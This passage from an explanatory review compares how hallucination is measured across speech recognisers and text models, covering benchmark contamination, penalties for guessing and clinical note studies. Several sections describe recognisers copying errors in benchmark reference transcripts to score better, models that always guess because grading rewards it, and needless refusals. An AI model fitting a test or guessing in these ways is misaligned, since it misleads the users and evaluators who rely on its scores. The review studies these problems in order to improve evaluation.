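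In 441 cases the reference transcript left out something audible. In the other 672 it had a wrong or extra word, so a recogniser that matched it would output something the speaker never said.

The team then counted how many of the flagged errors each of 11 open recognisers copied. For each of the four that had done the flagging, they used only errors that the other three agreed on. The table also gives results for the same clips with eight seconds of unrelated conversation added to the end, and for new Parliament recordings from June 2026, which have their own reference errors.

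| Recogniser | VoxPopuli | With conversation added | New recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30% | 6% | 12% |
| Canary-Qwen | 23% | 5% | 15% |
| Granite-Speech | 21% | 20% | 12% |
| Higgs Audio | 21% | 3% | 17% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 19% | 5% | 19% |
| Parakeet | 18% | 6% | 12% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 9% | 4% | 9% |
| Moonshine | 6% | 4% | 10% |
| Voxtral | 4% | 3% | 13% |
| Kimi-Audio | 3% | 4% | 14% |
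| Whisper large-v3 | 2% | 2% | 7% |

The six recognisers at the top of the table also had the six lowest WERs on VoxPopuli, 5.4% to 5.8%, while the others had 6.5% or more. On average, the six copied 22% of the errors and the other five copied 5%. Since the errors affect about 3% of the words, the extra copying should lower the six recognisers' WER by roughly half a percentage point, which is a large part of the gap between the two groups.

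Mishearing can't explain this pattern. Unrelated conversation at the end of a clip removed most of the copying in five of the six recognisers, although it should not change how they transcribe the beginning. On the new recordings, the gap between the two groups shrank from about 17 percentage points to about 4. Six recognisers dropped the "Thank you" in the original clip, but none did when a generic synthetic voice read the same sentence. Phi-4 dropped the opening thanks in every clip of this kind that the team examined, but when asked to translate the same audio into Spanish, it included the thanks 61% of the time.

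### Numbers that nobody could hear

The second test removes the evidence altogether. Lebryk and colleagues silenced a number in each recording and checked whether the recogniser wrote it anyway.

*Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, an article for general readers by Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird, gives an example of how a recogniser can score better by reproducing the reference transcript than by transcribing the audio. The speaker mentions "more than one thousand six hundred amendments" to a draft budget, but the reference has "more than 1 amendments to the 2011 draft budget". The researchers also silenced the year in the audio. A recogniser that writes "1,600" and leaves out the year is counted as making two errors, while one that writes "1" and "2011" is counted as making none.

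Four of the 11 recognisers output "1" or "one". All 11 output "2011", though the article's text reports this for only one. Even Whisper, which rarely reproduces VoxPopuli's mistakes, supplied the year, so the rest of the speech may have made it easy to predict. A single recovered number is therefore weak evidence that a recogniser has adapted to the test.

To allow for guesses of this kind, the team calculated an "audio lift" for each silenced number *r*:

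$$\lambda(r) = \frac{\log p(r \mid x) - \log p(r \mid x_{\emptyset})}{\text{number of characters in } r}$$

Here *x* is the clip with only the number silenced, and *x*<sub>∅</sub> is the clip with everything silenced. The recogniser receives the surrounding words of the transcript in both cases. A positive lift means the rest of the recording made the missing number more likely.

Cohere Transcribe's average lift was 1.52 on the real recordings and 0.54 when a generic voice read the same sentences. A lift of 1.52 makes a four-character number such as "2011" more than 400 times as likely, and a lift of 0.54 makes it about nine times as likely. Since the words were the same, the difference must come from the sound of the recording. Whisper's lift rose from 0.70 to 1.01 with the generic voice, so poor synthetic speech is unlikely to explain Cohere's fall.

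On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, some of the strongest recognisers recovered 30% to 40% of the silenced numbers, and several recovered fewer from new audiobook readers. The evidence from VoxPopuli is more mixed. Cohere recovered 18.5% of the numbers on VoxPopuli and 7.4% on the new Parliament recordings, but for most other recognisers the two rates differed by only a few points.

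A third test uses different spellings that sound the same. Some LibriSpeech references have "anyone" and others have the older "any one". A recogniser that chose at random would match both spellings at most half the time, and eight of the 11 recognisers did better. This is the least worrying result, because a recogniser could infer the spelling from the old-fashioned prose.

### Memorised, or well trained?

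None of this proves that the recognisers had trained on the test clips. About 40% of the speakers in VoxPopuli's test portion also appear in the training portion of the public version, but the six recognisers copied no more errors for those speakers (22%) than for the rest (26%). Training transcripts that leave out "Thank you" could also teach a recogniser to do the same, even if it had never trained on the test clips. Lebryk and colleagues do not say what the cause is. Hume has its own benchmark with private recordings, so it stands to gain if public ones look weak, but the team has published its code.

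Test data sometimes leaks into training data. *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (2025) found that even a tiny amount of test transcripts in an LLM's training text can bias a speech recogniser built on that LLM. Repeating sentences between training and test recordings can also lower the error rate. In *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (2026), the speakers read from shared prompts, so some test sentences had also appeared in training, read by other people. The retrained recogniser's error rate was 4.89% on those sentences and 8.32% on new ones of similar length.

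Correcting the reference transcripts changes scores substantially. For *AA-WER v2.0* (2026), Artificial Analysis reviewed the transcripts of VoxPopuli and of Earnings22, a set of company earnings calls, by hand. After the corrections, average WER fell by 3.5 percentage points on VoxPopuli and 5.6 on Earnings22. Whisper large-v3, which had copied the fewest VoxPopuli errors, improved by 5.1 points there. Google's Chirp 2 was the only model to get worse, by 1.4 points, as one would expect if it had been copying the mistakes.

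Faulty reference transcripts also distort hallucination scores such as HER and SHALLOW, because a model that correctly transcribes an audible "Thank you" appears to have invented it if the reference leaves it out. The *HALAS* annotators avoided this problem by listening to the audio. Written tests have the same weakness, which is why Artificial Analysis corrected faulty questions when it revised AA-Omniscience.

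### Questions chosen because they cause trouble

Hallucination tests often consist of hard or misleading items, because a random sample of ordinary requests would contain few failures. Such tests compare models efficiently, but the resulting hallucination rate depends heavily on the choice of items.

In *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the questions while keeping the model the same. They started with 500 prompts about supplied sources, on topics from cooking to crime. A small model, Mistral 7B, answered each prompt, and an LLM judge rated the answer from 0 (no hallucination) to 100. Mistral 7B also served as the editor, rewriting each prompt to provoke a worse answer. After up to five rounds, the team kept the highest-scoring version of each prompt.

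The average score rose from 25 to 82 for unsupported additions and from 29 to 79 for errors of interpretation or reasoning. From the second round on, the model even received feedback on its last answer and was told to hallucinate less.

Part of this rise is an artefact, because scores vary between attempts and keeping the highest of several would raise the average even if the edits had no effect. Some edited prompts were also unfair, since common edits removed part of the source or an instruction to rely on it. An expert checked 50 prompts and found that only 35 could be answered from the source alone. But of the 219 prompts that passed stricter automated checks, 89 (41%) still produced unsupported claims.

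The choice of prompts also affects which model looks worst. The team took 200 prompts written to make Mistral 7B hallucinate and tried them on four other models. For each of the five models, between 107 and 114 of the prompts scored at least 80, so the models look about equally prone to hallucination. Yet only 20 prompts scored that high with all five, and the rank correlation between any two models' scores was between 0.04 and 0.19. A test made only of one model's worst failures would therefore be harder for that model than for its rivals. *Careless Whisper* had this problem when it compared Whisper with rival services.

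Lee and colleagues describe their scores as a measure of vulnerability, not of how common hallucination is in ordinary use. The two are related by

$$R = s\,r_{\text{test}} + (1-s)\,r_{\text{rest}}$$

where *R* is the rate users experience, *s* is the share of their requests that resemble the test items, and the two *r* terms are the rates on those requests and on all others. Suppose that a model fails on 41% of the difficult requests and 0.5% of the rest. If 1% of requests are difficult, its overall rate is 0.9%. If 20% are, it is 8.6%. A stress test gives no information about *s*, so someone who wants the overall rate needs an unselected sample of real use, such as the interviews in *Careless Whisper* or the clinical notes from Davis.

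### Short clips and few languages

Speech benchmarks consist mostly of short English clips. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) criticises this and describes a public ranking, run by the AI platform Hugging Face, that adds separate tracks for long recordings and for German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. These are all major European languages, so the ranking still gives little idea of how recognisers handle most of the world's languages.

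According to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm's current test has 1,103 recordings. All but six last less than two minutes, and those six are earnings calls of about 14 to 22 minutes. Some faults appear only in long recordings. The repetition loops that *Murmur* found in VibeVoice-ASR, for example, never occurred in a recording shorter than 30 minutes, so this test would have missed them.

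Cleaning the test also made it narrower. Artificial Analysis dropped AMI-SDM, a set of meetings recorded with one distant microphone, because correcting its many transcript errors would have required too many judgement calls. Half of the overall score now comes from a private set of scripted requests that people read aloud, about 70% of them in quiet rooms. Developers can't train on these private recordings, but they are fairly easy to transcribe. The leading recogniser in February 2026, ElevenLabs Scribe v2, had a WER of 1.6% on them, compared with 4.1% on the earnings calls.

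Word error rate (WER) can't measure the text a speech recogniser outputs for a recording without speech, because the formula divides by the number of words in the reference transcript, which is zero.

Tests in more languages can count differences in script as recognition errors. *REMORA* (2026), which describes a voice-operated memory assistant, reports a WER of 5.7% on clear audiobook recordings and 77.4% on speech that mixes languages. Much of the second figure comes from a script mismatch. The references use Devanagari, the script of Hindi, while the recogniser writes in Latin letters, so a correctly recognised word can still count as wrong. Someone who saw only the 77.4% might conclude that the recogniser was inventing most of its output.

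Text tests have similar gaps. AA-Omniscience is only in English. Translations from Dinka and Kanuri often contain invented content, which suggests that tests limited to languages with plenty of training text miss the worst problems.

### What the output leaves out

Most hallucination scores don't measure whether a text includes the important information. *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models for medical summarization tasks* (2025) lists hallucination and omission as separate criteria, so a summary that contains very little can still score well on hallucination.

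WER counts missing words, but in VoxPopuli it can give a better score to a transcript that omits speech, because 441 of the flagged errors are places where the reference lacks something audible.

In question answering, a needless refusal is the equivalent of an omission. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends reporting avoidable refusals and the share of questions answered alongside the errors. It also warns that a good score on a dataset such as RAGTruth shows that a system can find unsupported passages, not that it writes fewer of them. Short-answer tests can also miss invented details that accompany a correct answer.

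### Change the main tests, or add new ones?

Kalai and colleagues argue that better hallucination tests will not be enough while most other tests reward guessing. They imagine two models with the same knowledge, where model A says when it is unsure and never hallucinates, while model B always guesses. B scores higher on every test that gives no credit for "I don't know", so A's better result on one hallucination test will do little to change developers' preferences. The researchers therefore want mainstream tests to penalise errors, including SWE-bench, in which models fix real software bugs.

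Jackson and colleagues, who built AA-Omniscience, agree that grading without penalties for wrong answers encourages models to attempt every question. They propose using a dedicated test that exposes guessing by penalizing wrong answers. They also argue that a model should never make up a fact, but that an attempt at new code can be useful even if it might not work.

Kalai and colleagues don't require the same penalty for wrong answers on every task, and they accept that the right one depends on the use. A failed bug fix does little harm if automatic tests catch it, while a false drug dose may go unnoticed. A test that penalises wrong answers can also form part of a general ranking. AA-Omniscience counts towards Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, so guessing has some effect on a model's overall score.

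Researchers also disagree about whether to tell the model that wrong answers are penalized. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests systems that retrieve documents before answering. It deducts four points for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile only when a system is at least 80% confident. It doesn't tell the systems about the penalty, because the aim is to measure how the products behave as sold.

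Kalai and colleagues concede that hidden penalties for errors are closer to ordinary use, but object that the ranking of models then depends on a number the models aren't given. On SimpleQA, for example, GPT-5-mini overtakes o4-mini once the penalty for an error exceeds about 0.08 points (calculated from their results). If the question states the penalty, a single model can adjust to it and could be best whatever its size.

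### Do models adjust?

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt stated a confidence threshold and offered credit equal to that threshold for abstaining, as Kalai and colleagues propose. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%.

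The remedy's apparent success came from the models responding to the wording rather than the threshold. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made them abstain more, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line in place and by 5.5 points without it. Some models declined a question at a low threshold and then answered it at a higher one, which makes no sense if their confidence stayed the same.

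To test whether the models failed because they couldn't estimate how likely an answer was to be correct, Moon gave them the probability. They then only had to compare it with the threshold, but they averaged 0.04 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly).

Larger models are better at adjusting to the threshold. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as it rose, though still not enough. Part of the case for changing the main tests is that developers would then train models for them, and Moon's models had mostly not been trained to follow thresholds. But when Moon trained one of them to follow particular thresholds, it did not follow new ones consistently. A test with stated penalties should therefore report both how often a model abstains and whether its abstention changes with the threshold.

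### What has changed since 2025

The major general benchmarks show little sign of having changed their scoring. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (September 2026) examined four of the best known, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, and found that none gives any credit for declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten other benchmarks in 2025, so this is not a follow-up of that review.

The changes so far have come mainly in newer and more specialised tests, such as the hallucination penalty in Harvey LAB-AA.

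The people who run speech leaderboards have changed the recordings and transcripts more than the scoring. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* announced private test sets in May 2026, but the default average WER still uses only public ones. The leaderboard has since added a "Benchmark fitting" tab, which shows how often each recogniser reproduces errors in VoxPopuli's reference transcripts. The default average still includes those errors, so reproducing them improves a recogniser's score.

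## Can a hallucination rate for speech be compared with one for text?

A hallucination rate for speech usually cannot be compared with one for text, because researchers differ in what they counted, what they divided by and how they chose the items. The table compares four of the main published rates.

| Test | Rate | What the researchers counted | What they divided by | How they chose the items |
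|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues | 1.4% | Segments with invented text in at least one of two runs | All segments | Recorded interviews, with no selection for difficulty |
| *HALAS* | 21.4% to 43.8% | Segments with words that match nothing in the audio | All annotated segments | Segments on which seven recognisers disagreed most |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1, Artificial Analysis | 57% for Claude Fable 5.2 (calculated), 4% for the lowest models | Wrong answers | Answers that were not correct | Difficult specialist questions |
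| MISHAP-Bench, Soi and colleagues | 36.1% to 74.8% | Responses with an unsupported claim | All responses | Questions written to mislead |

The rate for Claude Fable 5.2 in December 2026 (57%) is 40 times the rate for Whisper in 2023 (1.4%) partly because the two are calculated differently. The 57% leaves out the questions that Fable 5.2 answered correctly, and the model was wrong on only 12% of all the questions. Leaving out the segments that Whisper transcribed perfectly would raise its rate too, from 1.4% to 4.3% if a third of the segments contained an error of any kind.

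Rates for a single kind of text vary just as widely. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates in that field ranging from 1.47% to 61.6%.

Even rates with the same name can measure different things. The hallucination error rate of Atwany and colleagues is a share of segments. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition*, like the study of Assamese speech, counts extra pieces of text. It divides the number of extra tokens in the output by the number of tokens in the reference transcript.

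Such a count can miss invented words that replace real speech, and it can greatly exaggerate a harmless error. In an example from Atwany and colleagues' instructions to their judge, the speaker says "Indeed, ah!" and the recogniser writes "Ay ay indeed ay ay ay ay ay ay". The judge should not label this a hallucination, but the output has seven more words than the two-word reference, so the token formula gives 350% if each word is one token.

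The token-based results also don't fit the paper's own formula. The paper reports a hallucination error rate of 52.01% for its basic model on audiobooks, but an insertion rate of only 3.69%. It defines hallucinated words as a kind of insertion, so the first figure should not be higher than the second, let alone 14 times as high. The researchers probably divided by something other than the length of the reference.

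### From segments to hours and words

The *Careless Whisper* rate is easy to convert into other units, because Koenecke and colleagues report the amount of audio and the average length of a segment. The 187 hallucinated segments came from nearly 40 hours of audio, or about 4.7 per hour. The 5,335 segments from speakers with aphasia averaged 12 words, and the 7,805 from the control group averaged 16, so the total is

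$$5{,}335 \times 12 + 7{,}805 \times 16 = 188{,}900 \text{ words}$$

That is about one hallucinated segment per 1,000 spoken words. These figures count a segment if it was hallucinated in either of two runs. A single run produced about 156 hallucinated segments, or 3.9 per hour and 0.8 per 1,000 words.

Neither figure applies directly to faster speech. The people in these recordings spoke about 79 words a minute, including pauses. At 150 words a minute, an hour of speech (9,000 words) would have about seven hallucinated segments in a single run if hallucinations depend on the number of words, or about four if they depend on the length of the recording. The study doesn't show which is true, since speakers with aphasia had more hallucinations per word than the control group but fewer per hour.

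Some text rates allow a similar conversion. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in clinical notes written by LLMs. If the average sentence has 15 words, that is about one hallucinated sentence per 1,000 words, close to Whisper's rate.

But a clinical note is much shorter than the conversation it records. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025), simulated visits averaged 13.4 minutes and the scribes' notes averaged 444 words. At that rate, an hour of conversation would produce about 2,000 words of notes, with about two hallucinated sentences. Whisper's single-run figure is nearly four hallucinated segments per hour. The note-writing LLMs therefore look about twice as reliable as Whisper per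 hour of conversation, although the two systems look about equally reliable per word of output.

### Why a quiz score has no equivalent

If the average AA-Omniscience answer had three words, Fable 5.2's 12 wrong answers per 100 questions would equal 40 errors per 1,000 words. If the test also asked for an explanation, and the answers grew to 30 words without new errors, the rate would fall to 4 per 1,000, even though the model knew no more than before. The test's instructions affect the rate in this way because they determine how long the answers are, whereas in transcription the speaker determines how many words the output should have.

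Converting to hours doesn't work either, because a question has no duration. Estimating how many questions people ask a chatbot in an hour wouldn't solve this, because most of them would be easier than the ones in this test. A rate per hour of use would require a random sample of real questions.

### Severity, and what readers notice

None of the four rates in the first table accounts for severity, and researchers who do grade it use different scales. In the pilot by Taylor and colleagues, 22% of the hallucinations scored 4 or 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a study at a Japanese hospital, uses only two levels. It classes 10 of 19 hallucinations (53%) as major, meaning they affected diagnosis or management of the patient's condition.

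The choice of cut-off could explain most of this gap. Taylor and colleagues' doctors gave a rating of 3 to errors such as a false statement that a patient was on methadone, which could easily affect treatment. Counting hallucinations rated 3 as serious raises the share from 22% to 56%.

The rates also don't show whether a reader would notice the error. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* separates obvious changes of meaning from non-obvious ones. A dentist who reads "the upper left K9 is measly angulated" will see that something is wrong. But if the recogniser writes "upper left canine" for "upper right canine", the sentence still makes sense, and a dentist could treat the wrong tooth.

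Both of these are mishearings, but invented text also varies in how easy it is to notice. Readers will notice a repetition loop but may miss a plausible extra sentence. Errors in short factual answers are the hardest to notice, because a wrong date looks just like a right one and there is no surrounding text to contradict it.

### What it takes to check

| Output | Evidence | How to check one statement | What can go wrong |
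|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The recording | Replay that moment | The speech is unclear, or someone has deleted the audio |
| Summary or clinical note | The document or recording | Look for a supporting passage | A faulty transcript can support a false note |
| Answer from memory | Facts about the world | Find a reliable source | Sources conflict, go out of date or don't cover the subject |

A transcript is usually the quickest to check, since each sentence corresponds to one moment in the recording. But a person who replays that moment may still be unable to make out the words clearly. In *HALAS*, the arbitrators marked 14% of the examples as inaudible for this reason.

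One passage can confirm that a source supports a statement in its summary. But a checker who suspects the model made the statement up may have to read the whole source to be sure, because support could be anywhere in it. When a model answers from memory, the search may never end, because failing to find a source for an obscure claim doesn't prove the claim false.

Errors in notes written by AI scribes can also be hard to classify. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* reports that some doctors could not tell whether a mistake in a note was a transcription error or a misunderstanding, which made their work harder.

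### Speech and text on the same material

A direct comparison would test a speech tool and a text tool on the same material. Soi and colleagues come close by asking about both the recording and outside facts for the same clips. But they use a different kind of trick question for each, and nothing ensures that the two kinds are equally hard. Aristombayeva and colleagues present the same news articles as text, audio and transcripts, but they test detectors rather than the tools that hallucinate.

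The most useful evidence comes from medical notes. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 327 recordings of nurses in Taiwan dictating in a mixture of Mandarin and English. The same LLM, GPT-4o, wrote notes from three transcripts of each recording, one by a person, one by Whisper large-v2 and one by a version of Whisper retrained on nurses' speech. The researchers then measured how much of each note had no support in the human transcript.

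| Source of the transcript | Transcription error rate | Average unsupported share of a note | Notes with unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | – | 2.35% | 28 (8.6%) |
| Retrained Whisper | 6.67% | 2.51% | 26 (8.0%) |
| Original Whisper | 44.79% | 8.98% | 65 (20%) |

Almost all of the unsupported content seems to come from the writing stage when the transcript is good, but most of it comes from transcription when the original Whisper is used. The choice of unit also matters, since the notes based on human transcripts did slightly better by share of content and slightly worse by number of notes, though these differences are too small to mean much. GPT-4o judged its own notes, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not measure its accuracy with a formal human review.

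The 8.98% is the rate of unsupported content in the LLM's notes, not the rate at which Whisper invents text. If Whisper mishears "fifteen" as "fifty" and the LLM copies the number, Su and colleagues would count unsupported content in the note, but *HALAS* would record no hallucination in the transcript.

In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used Whisper large-v3 to transcribe 272 simulated consultations, varying only the background noise, and had the same LLM write a note from each transcript. Mild noise from offices, cafeterias and traffic raised the word error rate from 16.54% to 17.25%. It also doubled the share of notes that an LLM judge rated unsafe, from 13.6% to 27.2%, even though the share of inserted words in the transcripts fell from 2.99% to 2.48%. Judged by inserted words alone, the system would have appeared to improve.

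Mishearing may explain only part of this increase. The notes gained about 2.7 new errors for every extra transcription error, which suggests that small changes in the transcript led the LLM to write a noticeably different note. Repeating the test with harmless changes of wording would help show how much of the increase came from the noise.

Anderson and colleagues examined both transcription and note-writing in five commercial AI scribes, using 14 simulated visits. Four of the scribes made an average of 13.9 potentially important transcription errors per visit, and about a fifth of these reached the note. Across the notes from all five, 26.3% of the key details on a checklist were missing or wrong. Because transcription errors were counted per visit and note errors were measured as a share of the checklist, the two figures don't show which stage was less reliable.

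Neither figure is a hallucination rate. Omissions made up about three-quarters of the errors in the notes, and hallucinations were relatively infrequent. Nine of the 13 errors that could have caused severe harm or death involved omissions.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would start with a random sample of ordinary work, such as a month of consultations at several clinics, recorded with patients' consent. For each consultation, the researchers would collect the recogniser's transcript, a note that an LLM wrote from a human transcript, and a note from the complete system. This would separate the two stages, as Su and colleagues did, and also measure how much the recogniser invents in the transcript.

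Clinicians would then listen to the recording and mark every statement it did not support, using the same definition for transcripts and notes. They would grade severity on the same scale and list important omissions separately. This would be slow but possible. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, a doctor graded each summary while listening to the recording.

The results would also need a common unit. A rate per word favours a tool that pads its output, so a rate per consultation is better. The consultation is the same for both tools, and a clinic could see how many in every 100 led to a serious invention in the transcript or the note. Correction effort would be a useful second measure, although it would miss any error that the clinician failed to notice. *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction* estimates the number of words corrected in transcripts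 per minute of consultation, and the same calculation would work for notes.

Taylor and colleagues' pilot already meets some of these conditions, although its volunteer doctors judged the notes without the recordings. Its 9 serious hallucinations in 356 notes give a rate of 2.5%, but with so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.2% to 4.7%. If one system's rate were 2.5% and another's were half that, researchers would need about 1,800 notes from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

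This comparison would exclude chatbots that answer from memory, because they have no recording to work from. For those chatbots, researchers could sample real user questions and count the serious errors per 100 questions. Comparing that figure with the number of serious errors per 100 consultations would show which service needs more checking each time it is used. It would not show which technology is more reliable, because a question and a consultation involve different amounts of work.
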